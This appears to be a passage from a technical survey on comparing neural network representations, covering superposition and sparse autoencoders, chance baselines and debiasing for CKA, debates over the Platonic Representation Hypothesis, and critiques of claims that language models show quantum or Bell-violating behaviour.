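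SAEs trained only on the activations also did much better than the activations themselves, though not as well as decoders trained on the true features. However, the SAEs had the correct numbers of total and active latents, and the simulated features had no hierarchies. Researchers don't know these numbers for real networks, where SAEs can also merge correlated features or absorb one into another.

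For a more realistic test, the paper compares 630 pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP, using ImageNet photographs. For most pairs, one layer's latents predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's activations did. But the SAEs in this experiment were trained to reconstruct each layer's activations from the other layer's latents as well as from their own, so they were trained for the same prediction that the test measured. The latents are also a nonlinear function of the activations and have twice as many dimensions, so they might predict better than a linear regression on the activations even without superposition. The result is consistent with superposition in these models but is weak evidence for it.

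Longon and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each network, which avoids the first of these problems. They began with pairs of toy autoencoders that compressed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. They first used the weights to check how each network had distributed the features that both represented. For almost every unit, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. They then compared the networks with soft matching, a version of one-to-one matching that also works when the numbers of units differ. Replacing units with SAE latents raised the score considerably for networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8. They suspect that the smallest networks had too few features in common.

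They repeated the comparison on pairs of ImageNet classifiers trained from different random weights. In a vision transformer, SAE latents matched better than units in both layers they tested. In ResNet50, latents matched better in a late layer but worse in an intermediate one, perhaps because the intermediate layer had less superposition to undo and the SAEs added errors.

Linear regression shows the cost of these errors more clearly:

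| Regression | Compared with predicting units from units |
|---|---|
| From latents to the other network's units | Usually better |
| From latents to the other network's latents | Worse, except in the toy models with 32 units |

If both SAEs had recovered the same features perfectly, the second comparison would have given a perfect score. Longon and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it combines the errors of two SAEs. Latents also improved predictions of brain activity in people looking at photographs. In one participant, the improvement was 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer, and three others showed similar patterns. In this comparison too, only one side, the network's, went through an SAE.

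Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check how ResNet50 or the transformer arranges its features, and that an SAE may construct new representations instead of recovering existing ones. A low score between two sets of latents can therefore mean that the networks have different features or that the SAEs recovered them differently. One way to estimate how much the SAEs contribute would be to train two of them on the same network from different random seeds and compare their latents with the same score. Any shortfall from a perfect score would then come from the SAEs, since the network is identical.

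## When a high similarity score is an artefact

Superposition can make two networks with the same features look unrelated. The opposite error, in which unrelated networks score well above 0, is also common. A researcher can't interpret a CKA of 0.5 without knowing what the same calculation gives for unrelated networks. That baseline depends on the number of units, inputs and layers compared.

### What unrelated representations score

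Suppose two layers with d units each output independent, normally distributed numbers on n inputs. One might expect a linear CKA of 0. But CKA compares the Gram matrices of the inputs, and both have large diagonal entries, because each input's inner product with itself is about d. The other entries vary around 0 with a variance of d. Leaving aside the centring, the products of matching entries add up to about nd², nearly all of it from the diagonals, and the squared entries of each matrix add up to about nd² + n²d. The score is therefore

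CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

This is 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs, and 0.8 for 4,096 units on 1,000 inputs.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If the layers are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one layer has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the expected score is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of units.

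| Expected score of unrelated layers | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, 1,000 units | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Linear CKA, 4,096 units | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Other scores behaved differently in simulations by Gröger and colleagues. The average canonical correlation between unrelated layers was highest when the numbers of units and inputs were about equal. RSA with a rank correlation stayed near 0 because it leaves out the comparison of each input with itself.

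Width also inflates CKA when the layers are correlated. Suppose each unit in one layer correlates at 0.5 with its counterpart in the other, and all other pairs of units are independent. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.625 for layers of 1,000 units and 0.85 for layers of 4,096. Wider models can therefore look more similar than narrower ones whose units are just as strongly correlated.

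Real units correlate with each other, which lowers the baseline. A layer's effective number of dimensions is p = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ are the variances along its principal components in the sample. The baseline is the average CKA over all ways of shuffling one network's inputs, which is exactly √(p_X p_Y)/(n − 1) for n inputs. In the earlier example of 100 features that all correlate at 0.5, p is only 3.9. Two such layers have a baseline of about 0.004 on 1,000 inputs, compared with 0.09 for 100 independent units. Measuring the baseline is therefore safer than estimating it from width alone.

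### Debiased CKA and control data

Since the inflation comes from the diagonals, the standard correction removes them. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and changes the centring to match. If aᵢⱼ is an entry off the diagonal, rᵢ the sum of row i and t the sum of all entries, the corrected entry is

aᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

Unrelated layers then score about 0 on average, and sometimes slightly below.

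The correction matters most in neuroscience, where experiments often have few inputs and many measurements. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at photographs, using two controls. The random control replaced the recordings with a same-sized table of random numbers, to show how high the score gets from size alone. The shuffled control kept the recordings but changed the order of the photographs, so a classifier's activations for one photograph were matched with the brain's response to another.

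For brain scans (fMRI) of people viewing 720 photographs, uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher with the data in the correct order than with the order shuffled. For magnetic recordings (MEG), it was no higher. Debiased CKA was about 0 for both controls and positive for some brain areas in the fMRI data. Only the debiased scores reproduced the established finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

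Shuffled brain recordings and random numbers gave different uncorrected similarity scores. Murphy and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to a general pattern in brain responses, but correlations between neighbouring measurements might be enough to explain it, because they reduce the effective number of dimensions.

Debiased CKA treats the recorded units as the whole system, but neuroscientists usually have a small sample of neurons and want to compare the brain areas they came from. Sampling neurons adds a second bias, because the denominator of CKA compares each recorded neuron with itself. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) correct for the sampling of both inputs and neurons, and apply their estimator to recordings from three visual areas.

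No correction can remove the bias completely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They analyse a related measure, the squared distance between the two centred Gram matrices, which does have one, but they do not argue that it is better than other measures in general. The variance of their estimate is at most a constant times

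Dε + ε², with ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y

where D is the true squared distance, M the number of inputs, and N_X and N_Y the numbers of sampled units. The complexity of the inputs does not affect this rate, so photographs do not require exponentially more samples than simple shapes. With 1,000 inputs and 100 units per system, ε is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.020, whereas twice as many units would lower it to 0.011. The constant is unknown, so the formula shows how to divide effort between inputs and units but does not give error bars. The distance also depends on the scale of the activations and has no fixed maximum, which makes it harder to read than CKA.

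### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often do not know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that score is the highest of 768. If unrelated layers had independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the actual increase is smaller. But layers can also have different baselines, and the highest score is more likely to come from layers with high baselines. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and they are usually also wider.

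Gröger and colleagues correct for width and layer search together by including the search in the baseline:

1. Score every layer of network A against every layer of network B on the same inputs, and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for network B, using the same new order for all its layers.
3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled data and record the highest score.
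4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times with new shuffles.
5. Sort all the recorded scores, including T, and take the one 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

The last step keeps a perfect score at 1 and also corrects the inflation of real similarity. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, layers of 1,000 units had a raw score of 0.625 and a baseline of 0.5, and (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) is 0.25. (The threshold is slightly above the average baseline, so the method errs on the low side.)

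Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score does not work. In simulations with random data, the highest score still rose with the number of layers. If the baseline includes the same search for the highest score, unrelated networks score above 0 at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not, so a researcher would have to shuffle them in a way that preserves the grouping.

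### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that depends on such scores. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world. One of its arguments is that fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so more general models have fewer ways to differ.

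Their evidence was mostly based on mutual nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more visual tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared language models with vision models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair, they measured how much the image's nearest neighbours among the images overlapped with the caption's nearest neighbours among the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours that overlapped more with those of the vision models.

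Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison on 1,024 image–caption pairs with 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model. The number of units ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. At these ratios, independent units would give a CKA baseline between 0.16 and 0.89. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

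| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA was thus largely an artefact, unlike the trend in shared neighbours. After calibration, all 204 combinations remained significantly above chance on both kinds of score, including the global measures, but CKA no longer rose steadily with ability. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, although the combinations are not independent since they reuse the same language models.

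Another version of CKA, which gives weight only to inputs that are very close together and depends on their exact distances, showed no significant agreement for most combinations. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's account of relations, and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues' central result still holds after calibration because they relied mainly on shared neighbours.

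### Disputes over what converges

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores exact distances. It is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a network's minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. After the same calibration, this score also generally rose with the models' ability.

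They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. The trend weakened as this penalty became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. The stricter settings are very demanding. A link whose length differs by 10% keeps 91% of its weight at the most tolerant of the three settings, but less than 0.01% at the middle one.

The tree score depends on local structure as well as global structure. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two networks could therefore share many links without agreeing on how distant groups are arranged. The result supports the view that exact distances matter more than scale, but a score based only on the links between groups would be a stronger test.

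Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the agreement on neighbours itself. With only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may simply be the few other vehicles in the set. With millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on larger and larger collections:

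| | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the collection cannot explain the whole drop. When k stayed at 1% of the collection as it grew, the agreement between vision and language remained stable. Better language models also agreed more with DINOv2 at that ratio, but this trend disappeared with a million pairs and k = 10. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the shared neighbourhoods Gröger and colleagues found are coarse categories.

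A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level of 10 in 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance is not evidence of convergence to a single representation. Vision and language models share more structure than chance would produce, but most of their organisation differs at fine detail.

They also tested the prediction that alignment would keep rising. They evaluated 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pairs. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, alignment levelled off for the newer models, and a line fitted to the original models predicted their alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. They kept the vision models fixed, so they did not test whether alignment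 would rise if both kinds of model improved.

Low scores may also mislead. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares samples of 1,000 inputs and finds that SAE latents usually share more neighbours than the activations they come from, especially between vision and language models. One would expect this if superposition hides some of the agreement. However, samples of this size again test only coarse neighbourhoods.

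Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's original authors, said in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2026), excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, that half the field finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. Koepke and colleagues thank him for discussing their objections openly. *Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence but rejects the philosophical reading of it. It argues that the mathematics concerns only relations between inputs, and that the end point the mathematics identifies is a statistic of how often things occur together in the data rather than a model of reality itself.

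Even a real rise in alignment need not come from greater ability. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations:

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

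where S is the ratio of signal to noise and α the number of training examples per input dimension. Cleaner data always increases the correlation, but more data does not. With S = 10, the correlation is 0.42 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 at α = 1, and reaches 0.91 at α = 2. The low point is where the network has just enough parameters to fit every example, noise included. Nonlinear networks trained on real data showed a similar dip, and better performance on new data did not always go with greater alignment. The study did not include large language models, but it suggests comparing models trained on similar amounts of equally clean data before attributing alignment to ability.

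### When the inputs themselves are similar

Two networks can also score as similar because some inputs resemble each other before any network processes them, as two photographs of the sea have similar pixels. A wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the inner products between inputs, so even two untrained networks will place these photographs close together. Shuffling does not correct for this because it breaks the match between the networks' inputs, so the shuffled baseline lacks the similarity that the shared photographs produce.

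In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in the first layer of an image classifier, using 20 small photographs. They made two random networks by adding noise to every weight of a trained network. They also compared the trained network with a copy trained further on similar photographs.

| | Linear CKA | After correcting for input similarity |
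|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and its further trained copy | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Their correction works like a partial correlation. They compute the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw pixel values and subtract the multiple of it that best fits each network's Gram matrix K:

K − aK₀, with a = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

They then compute CKA from what remains, after removing any negative eigenvalues. In a larger test, they checked whether networks trained on two different photograph collections were more alike than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected score identified all 50 trained pairs. Ordinary CKA identified none or 28% of them, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, neither score identified more than a few.

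In a simulation, Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at 0. This is consistent with the point above because their inputs were normally distributed random vectors, which do not form groups of similar items as photographs do.

The correction has the same weaknesses as partial correlation. It removes only the linear effect of pixel similarity. It may also remove something the networks learned, since images with similar pixels often show similar objects. It is harder to apply to an image and its caption, because pixels and words have no common table of input similarities.

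Another approach is to compare inputs within one category, where the category cannot produce agreement. Koepke and colleagues did this with photographs from ImageNet and detailed captions. Within categories, the RSA score between vision and language models was 77–85% of the score between two vision models, compared with 51–58% across all photographs. Shared categories therefore do not account for all the agreement. A researcher could also shuffle captions only within categories, so that the baseline includes the effect of the categories. Both methods depend on labels, so they cannot rule out agreement caused by similarities that the labels miss, such as a common background.

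The choice of inputs can also change a similarity score. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree on each image and shows that selecting images by this measure can raise or lower the alignment between vision and language models.

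## Terms borrowed from physics and other fields, and what plain statistics already says

Much of the vocabulary for relations between features comes from physics, but each term also has a plain meaning in statistics or linear algebra. Some of the terms suggest that networks have quantum properties, and a few researchers have argued that they do.

### What the words stand for

| Term | In its original field | In a neural network |
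|---|---|---|
| Superposition | A quantum state that is a weighted sum of other states | Overlapping feature directions in the sum h = Wf, with values that a decoder can still recover |
| Interference | Waves that reinforce or cancel each other | The cross terms (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ in the readout of one feature |
| Entanglement | A joint quantum state of two systems that does not reduce to separate states | Features that correlate, overlap or are hard to change separately |
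| Gauge freedom | Several mathematical descriptions of one physical situation | An invertible change of basis that later weights undo |
| Lobes | Large regions of the brain | Clusters of latents that fire in the same texts and have similar directions |
| Crystals | Regular arrangements of atoms | Parallelograms of directions, as for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" |

Superposition in a neural network has little in common with quantum superposition beyond the use of weighted sums. A qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can be in a weighted sum of the states 0 and 1. Measuring it gives 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights, and changes its state. In a network, every feature has a definite value on each input, and a researcher can read the same activation vector repeatedly without changing it. The qubit's states 0 and 1 are also perpendicular, but under the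 definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition only if their directions are not all perpendicular.

The term "interference" is closer to its meaning in physics. The squared length of the sum of two vectors a and b is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b, and a cross term of the same form as 2a·b makes overlapping light waves brighter or dimmer. Costa and Tolooshams's effective interference is the average of such cross terms.

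"Entanglement" is the vaguest of these words. Mueller and colleagues use it for latents that change several concepts when steered, while other researchers use "feature entanglement" for overlapping directions. "Co-activation", "overlap" and "dependence under intervention" are clearer names for the specific relations. In probability, two quantities are dependent if their joint distribution is not the product of their separate distributions. Entangled particles can also produce correlations that no joint distribution can reproduce.

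In physics, "gauge freedom" usually involves a transformation that can differ from place to place, whereas Cain applies the same matrix to the activations for every input. "Lobes" and "crystals" come from Li and colleagues' study of SAE latents and describe only shapes and groupings.

### Why activations satisfy the Bell inequalities

In 1964, the physicist John Bell showed that ordinary probability limits how strongly certain measurements can correlate. The best-known version is the CHSH inequality, named after the initials of four physicists. Take four quantities s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ that each equal 1 or −1 on every trial. Then

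s₁s₃ + s₁s₄ + s₂s₃ − s₂s₄ = s₁(s₃ + s₄) + s₂(s₃ − s₄)

If s₃ and s₄ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The total is therefore 2 or −2 on every trial, so its average, S, lies between −2 and 2.

Pairs of entangled particles can reach an S of 2√2, or about 2.83. This is possible because an experimenter can measure only one of s₁ and s₂ on one particle and only one of s₃ and s₄ on the other, so the four averages in S come from four separate sets of trials. The particles need not have had definite values for all four quantities in any trial.

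Arthur Fine proved the converse in 1982. He assumed that each quantity has the same probabilities in both of the measured pairs that include it. If S and its three variants, each with the minus sign on a different term, all lie between −2 and 2, then one joint distribution for all four quantities can produce the probabilities for the four pairs. *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* (Halliwell, 2014) gives two short proofs. *Why quantum correlations are shocking* (2024) defines Bell inequalities in general as the constraints that follow from the existence of a joint distribution.

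A researcher can record all of a network's activations on an input in a single run. The four quantities could be whether each of two units is positive and whether each of two SAE latents fires. All four have a value on every input, so S cannot exceed 2, no matter how the network was trained or how much its features overlap. The same holds for any other yes-or-no properties of the activations, including nonlinear ones.

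The argument also applies to continuous activations. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* proves that a set of finite or continuous quantities has a joint distribution exactly when the quantities are independent given the value of some hidden variable. In a network without internal randomness, the input is such a variable, because it determines every activation.

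The results of interventions on a network also have a joint distribution, because each input has a definite result under every intervention. A researcher can run the same input with one feature ablated, then with another, then with both, whereas physicists cannot measure the same pair of particles again in its original state.

### Results combined from separate experiments

The argument does not apply to numbers from different sets of inputs. Suppose three units correlate at −0.6 in each pair, but a researcher measured each pair on a different collection of text. Correlations from one joint distribution must satisfy

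1 + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃ − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² ≥ 0

and here the left side is −0.51. No joint distribution fits all three numbers, but the explanation is simply that the units correlate differently in different texts.

Claims of quantum behaviour in language models come from experiments that combine results in this way. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025) calculated S from two language models' answers to different prompts and concluded that the models violate Bell's inequalities as people do. Sienicki (2026) replied that this is not a Bell test, because the choice of measurement is part of the prompt, and the prompt affects the model's internal state. Both answers can therefore depend on both choices. A simple program with access to both choices can reach an S of 4, the highest possible value, by giving opposite answers when both choices are the second option and equal answers otherwise.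 The 2025 paper reported an S of 4 and described it as stronger entanglement, but Sienicki points out that 4 is above the quantum limit. He interprets the result as a sign that the answers depend strongly on context.

One of his suggestions is to use isolated instances of a model. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2025) had already reported average S values between 1.2 and 2.8 from a test with language model agents. A larger study, *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026), used four separate instances per trial. Each had its own persona, such as a foreign surgeon or a bus driver, and interpreted a sentence with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". A second call converted the interpretations to 1 or −1. S exceeded 2 in 577 of 1,621 combinations of model,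 words and sampling settings. Agostino and colleagues concluded that no fixed meanings of a model's internal states can fully account for how it interprets text.

These values need another explanation. If the four products in a trial use the same four answers, they combine to exactly 2 or −2, so S cannot exceed 2. A higher value means that the products used different answers or that the calculation was not a simple average. Each setting also had only ten trials. If each of the four averages came from its own ten trials, and the true correlations were equal in size and gave an S of 2, the estimate of S would have a standard error of about 0.55 and would exceed 2 about half the time. Agostino and colleagues found that the spread of S was almost unrelated to benchmark scores and took this as a sign that S measures something new, but random error would also be unrelated to those scores.

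Answers to questions about separate sentences can also lack a common joint distribution. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024) studies this with ambiguous pronouns. There are three questions about which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, and two of them are asked in each context. If the two answers always agree in two of the contexts and always differ in the third, no single set of answers fits all three contexts.

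Using probabilities from the language model BERT for 52 million examples, Lo and colleagues found that 0.15% were contextual (had no joint distribution) under one definition and 71% under another. The definitions differ in how they correct for the direct effect of context on an answer, so the result depends heavily on that correction. The best statistical predictor of contextuality was the ordinary distance between BERT's prediction vectors for the two nouns. Lo and colleagues also note that contextuality arises only when the quantities cannot all be measured together, which rules it out for the activations from a single run.

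### Quantum models of ordinary data

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) make the strongest case for using quantum theory. They trained ordinary networks to predict the next token in sequences from random processes with a hidden state. Emneby and colleagues' small transformer learned one such process with three possible states, and had to track the probability of each. Other such processes would need infinitely many states, but a very small quantum system can generate them.

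One example is the Bloch Walk, which measures a single qubit over and over and outputs one of four tokens each time. After any sequence of tokens, two numbers, x and z, describe everything a predictor needs to know about the qubit. With the settings in the experiment, the probabilities of the four tokens are

(1 + 0.275z)/4, (1 − 0.275z)/4, (1 + 0.275x)/4 and (1 − 0.275x)/4

The numbers x and z both start at zero. When the first of the four tokens appears, z becomes (z + 0.275)/(1 + 0.275z) and x becomes −0.96x/(1 + 0.275z). The other tokens have similar rules. The model of the data is quantum because x and z describe the state of a qubit, but the tokens are ordinary data and the updates need only basic arithmetic. A network's activations can store x and z as two real numbers.

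Riechers and colleagues used least-squares probes to read these numbers from the activations of transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. They also used a "post-quantum" process, which no finite quantum system can generate but which has a simple three-dimensional model that follows neither classical nor quantum rules. For transformers and one of the recurrent designs, they compared the cosines between the probes' belief vectors with the cosines between the correct ones. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the smallest possible model of each process. For classical approximations that use only the last three tokens, it was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the quantum process and 0.36 for the post-quantum one. Networks with random weights gave much larger errors.

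For the Bloch Walk, this result almost follows from good prediction. The difference between the first two probabilities is 0.275z/2, so z can be calculated from the output of any network that gives the right probabilities. The final layer computes the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a shared constant, as a linear function of its input. The difference between the first two logarithms is within 3% of 0.55z, so a linear probe on that input should recover z, and likewise x, in any network that predicts well. This helps to explain why different architectures gave the same result. It does not show that earlier layers use x and z in their calculations, and showing that would require an intervention.

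The theory still helps a researcher decide what to look for. Covariance alone might show that the activations vary mainly in two dimensions, but the quantum model also predicts where each sequence should lie in that two-dimensional space.

Riechers and colleagues do not expect neural networks to replace quantum computers. A network may need up to d² dimensions to represent a quantum model with d dimensions, and d doubles with each additional qubit. Breaking RSA encryption would take a quantum computer with about 4,000 qubits. The researchers estimate that a network would need at least 2⁴⁰⁰¹ − 2 neurons to imitate such a computer, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

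### When a borrowed formalism is useful

A borrowed formalism should define a quantity that researchers can compute from a network's activations or weights, and it should predict something that covariance, overlap and interventions don't already show. The quantum models of Riechers and colleagues meet both conditions when the process behind the data is known, but nobody knows the smallest model of natural text. Representational similarity analysis and the distinction between filters and patterns, both from neuroscience, are also useful. Gauge freedom has a more limited use, as a reminder of which scores depend on the choice of coordinates.

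*Semantic Wave Functions* (Laine, 2025) proposes treating words as quantum states whose coordinates are complex numbers, each with a magnitude and a phase. A network's embeddings are real, and a list of m complex numbers contains the same information as a list of 2m real ones. The proposal therefore needs a rule for computing the phases from the network, and evidence that the resulting similarity scores predict the network's behaviour better than ordinary cosines.

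### Eigenvalues and groups of features

*Spectral Superposition* borrows operator theory, which physicists use to describe quantum measurements. It mainly studies the matrix F = WWᵀ, called the frame operator. Since Cov(h) = W Cov(f) Wᵀ, F is the covariance matrix the units would have if the features were uncorrelated with variance 1. F has the same non-zero eigenvalues as WᵀW, the Gram matrix of the feature directions, but unlike WᵀW, it does not change when the features are renumbered.

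The paper's example combines a hand game and a coin. Rock, paper and scissors have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails have opposite directions along a third axis. If all five directions have length 1, F has eigenvalue 1.5 for every direction in the plane and eigenvalue 2 for the third axis. Its eigenspaces, the sets of directions with the same eigenvalue, therefore separate the hand game from the coin.

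The theory predicts when features will form such groups. It uses a quantity from Elhage and colleagues, the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

This is 2/3 for each of rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for each of heads and tails, for a total of 3. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions m, and the paper proves that if it equals m, each feature lies in a single eigenspace.

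The proof uses the share of a feature's squared length that lies in each eigenspace. Let E be the average over eigenvalues λ, weighted by these shares. Then Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²/E[λ], while the numbers ‖wᵢ‖² E[1/λ] sum to m over all features. Since 1/E[λ] is less than E[1/λ] unless all the weight is on one eigenvalue, the Dᵢ can sum to m only if each feature lies in a single eigenspace.

In 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the prediction held approximately, with the total close to m. When features were very rare, the total fell slightly short and a few features spread over several eigenspaces. Shi and colleagues credit Scherlis and others (2022) with showing that features at this limit divide into perpendicular groups.

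Eigenspaces can hide some of the structure that inner products show. If two pairs of opposite directions are perpendicular to each other, every direction in their plane is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue 2, so the pairs look like one group even though they do not interfere with each other. Eigenspaces also do not show whether interference helps or harms. When a network projects its features onto their first m principal components, as in Prieto and colleagues' account of helpful interference, F is the identity matrix and the total of the Dᵢ is again m. To distinguish that case from harmful interference, one must know how the features correlate.

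The method also needs the feature directions, which researchers would have to estimate in a language model. The paper confirms that the total reaches m, but only in toy models. It describes its mathematics as identical to that of quantum mechanics, but the shared part is the decomposition of a matrix into perpendicular eigenspaces, which principal component analysis also uses.

### Counting features with entropy

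Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, borrow from information theory to estimate how many features a layer represents. They train an SAE and calculate pᵢ, latent i's share of the total activation of all latents over many inputs. The effective number of features is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and dividing it by the number of units gives their measure of superposition. Four latents with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. A count based on the covariance matrix of m units could never exceed m, because the matrix has at most m non-zero eigenvalues.

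They tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 units. The results from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' weights. In small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences, the count stayed at or below the number of units. When they compressed these networks further, performance collapsed, perhaps because the features of such tasks are active on too many inputs to share dimensions.

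The main application tested a prediction from Elhage and colleagues. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors), then training on such examples should reduce superposition. In image classifiers with two classes, this training instead raised the number of effective features, in some cases doubling it. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them.

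These results contradict the prediction of a general reduction. They do not settle whether interference makes networks vulnerable, because the count does not use the feature directions and so cannot measure interference.

The count can be smaller than the number of units needed to store the features without interference, although Bereska and colleagues interpret it as that minimum. If the four features with unequal shares vary independently and a layer has three units, the measure is 2.6/3, which is below 1 and so suggests no superposition, even though at least two of the four directions must overlap.

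The count also depends on the SAE's size and L1 penalty. With a weak penalty, it kept rising as the SAE grew, because single features split into several latents, but it levelled off with a stronger penalty. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the count to compare networks under the same SAE settings.

Correlated latents cause a similar error because the formula treats each latent as separate. If one of four equally active latents splits into two that always fire together, each with half the original activation, the count rises from 4 to 4.8 although the network has not changed. Bereska and colleagues suggest using co-activation to identify such latents and count them as one, but this could also merge different features that usually occur together.
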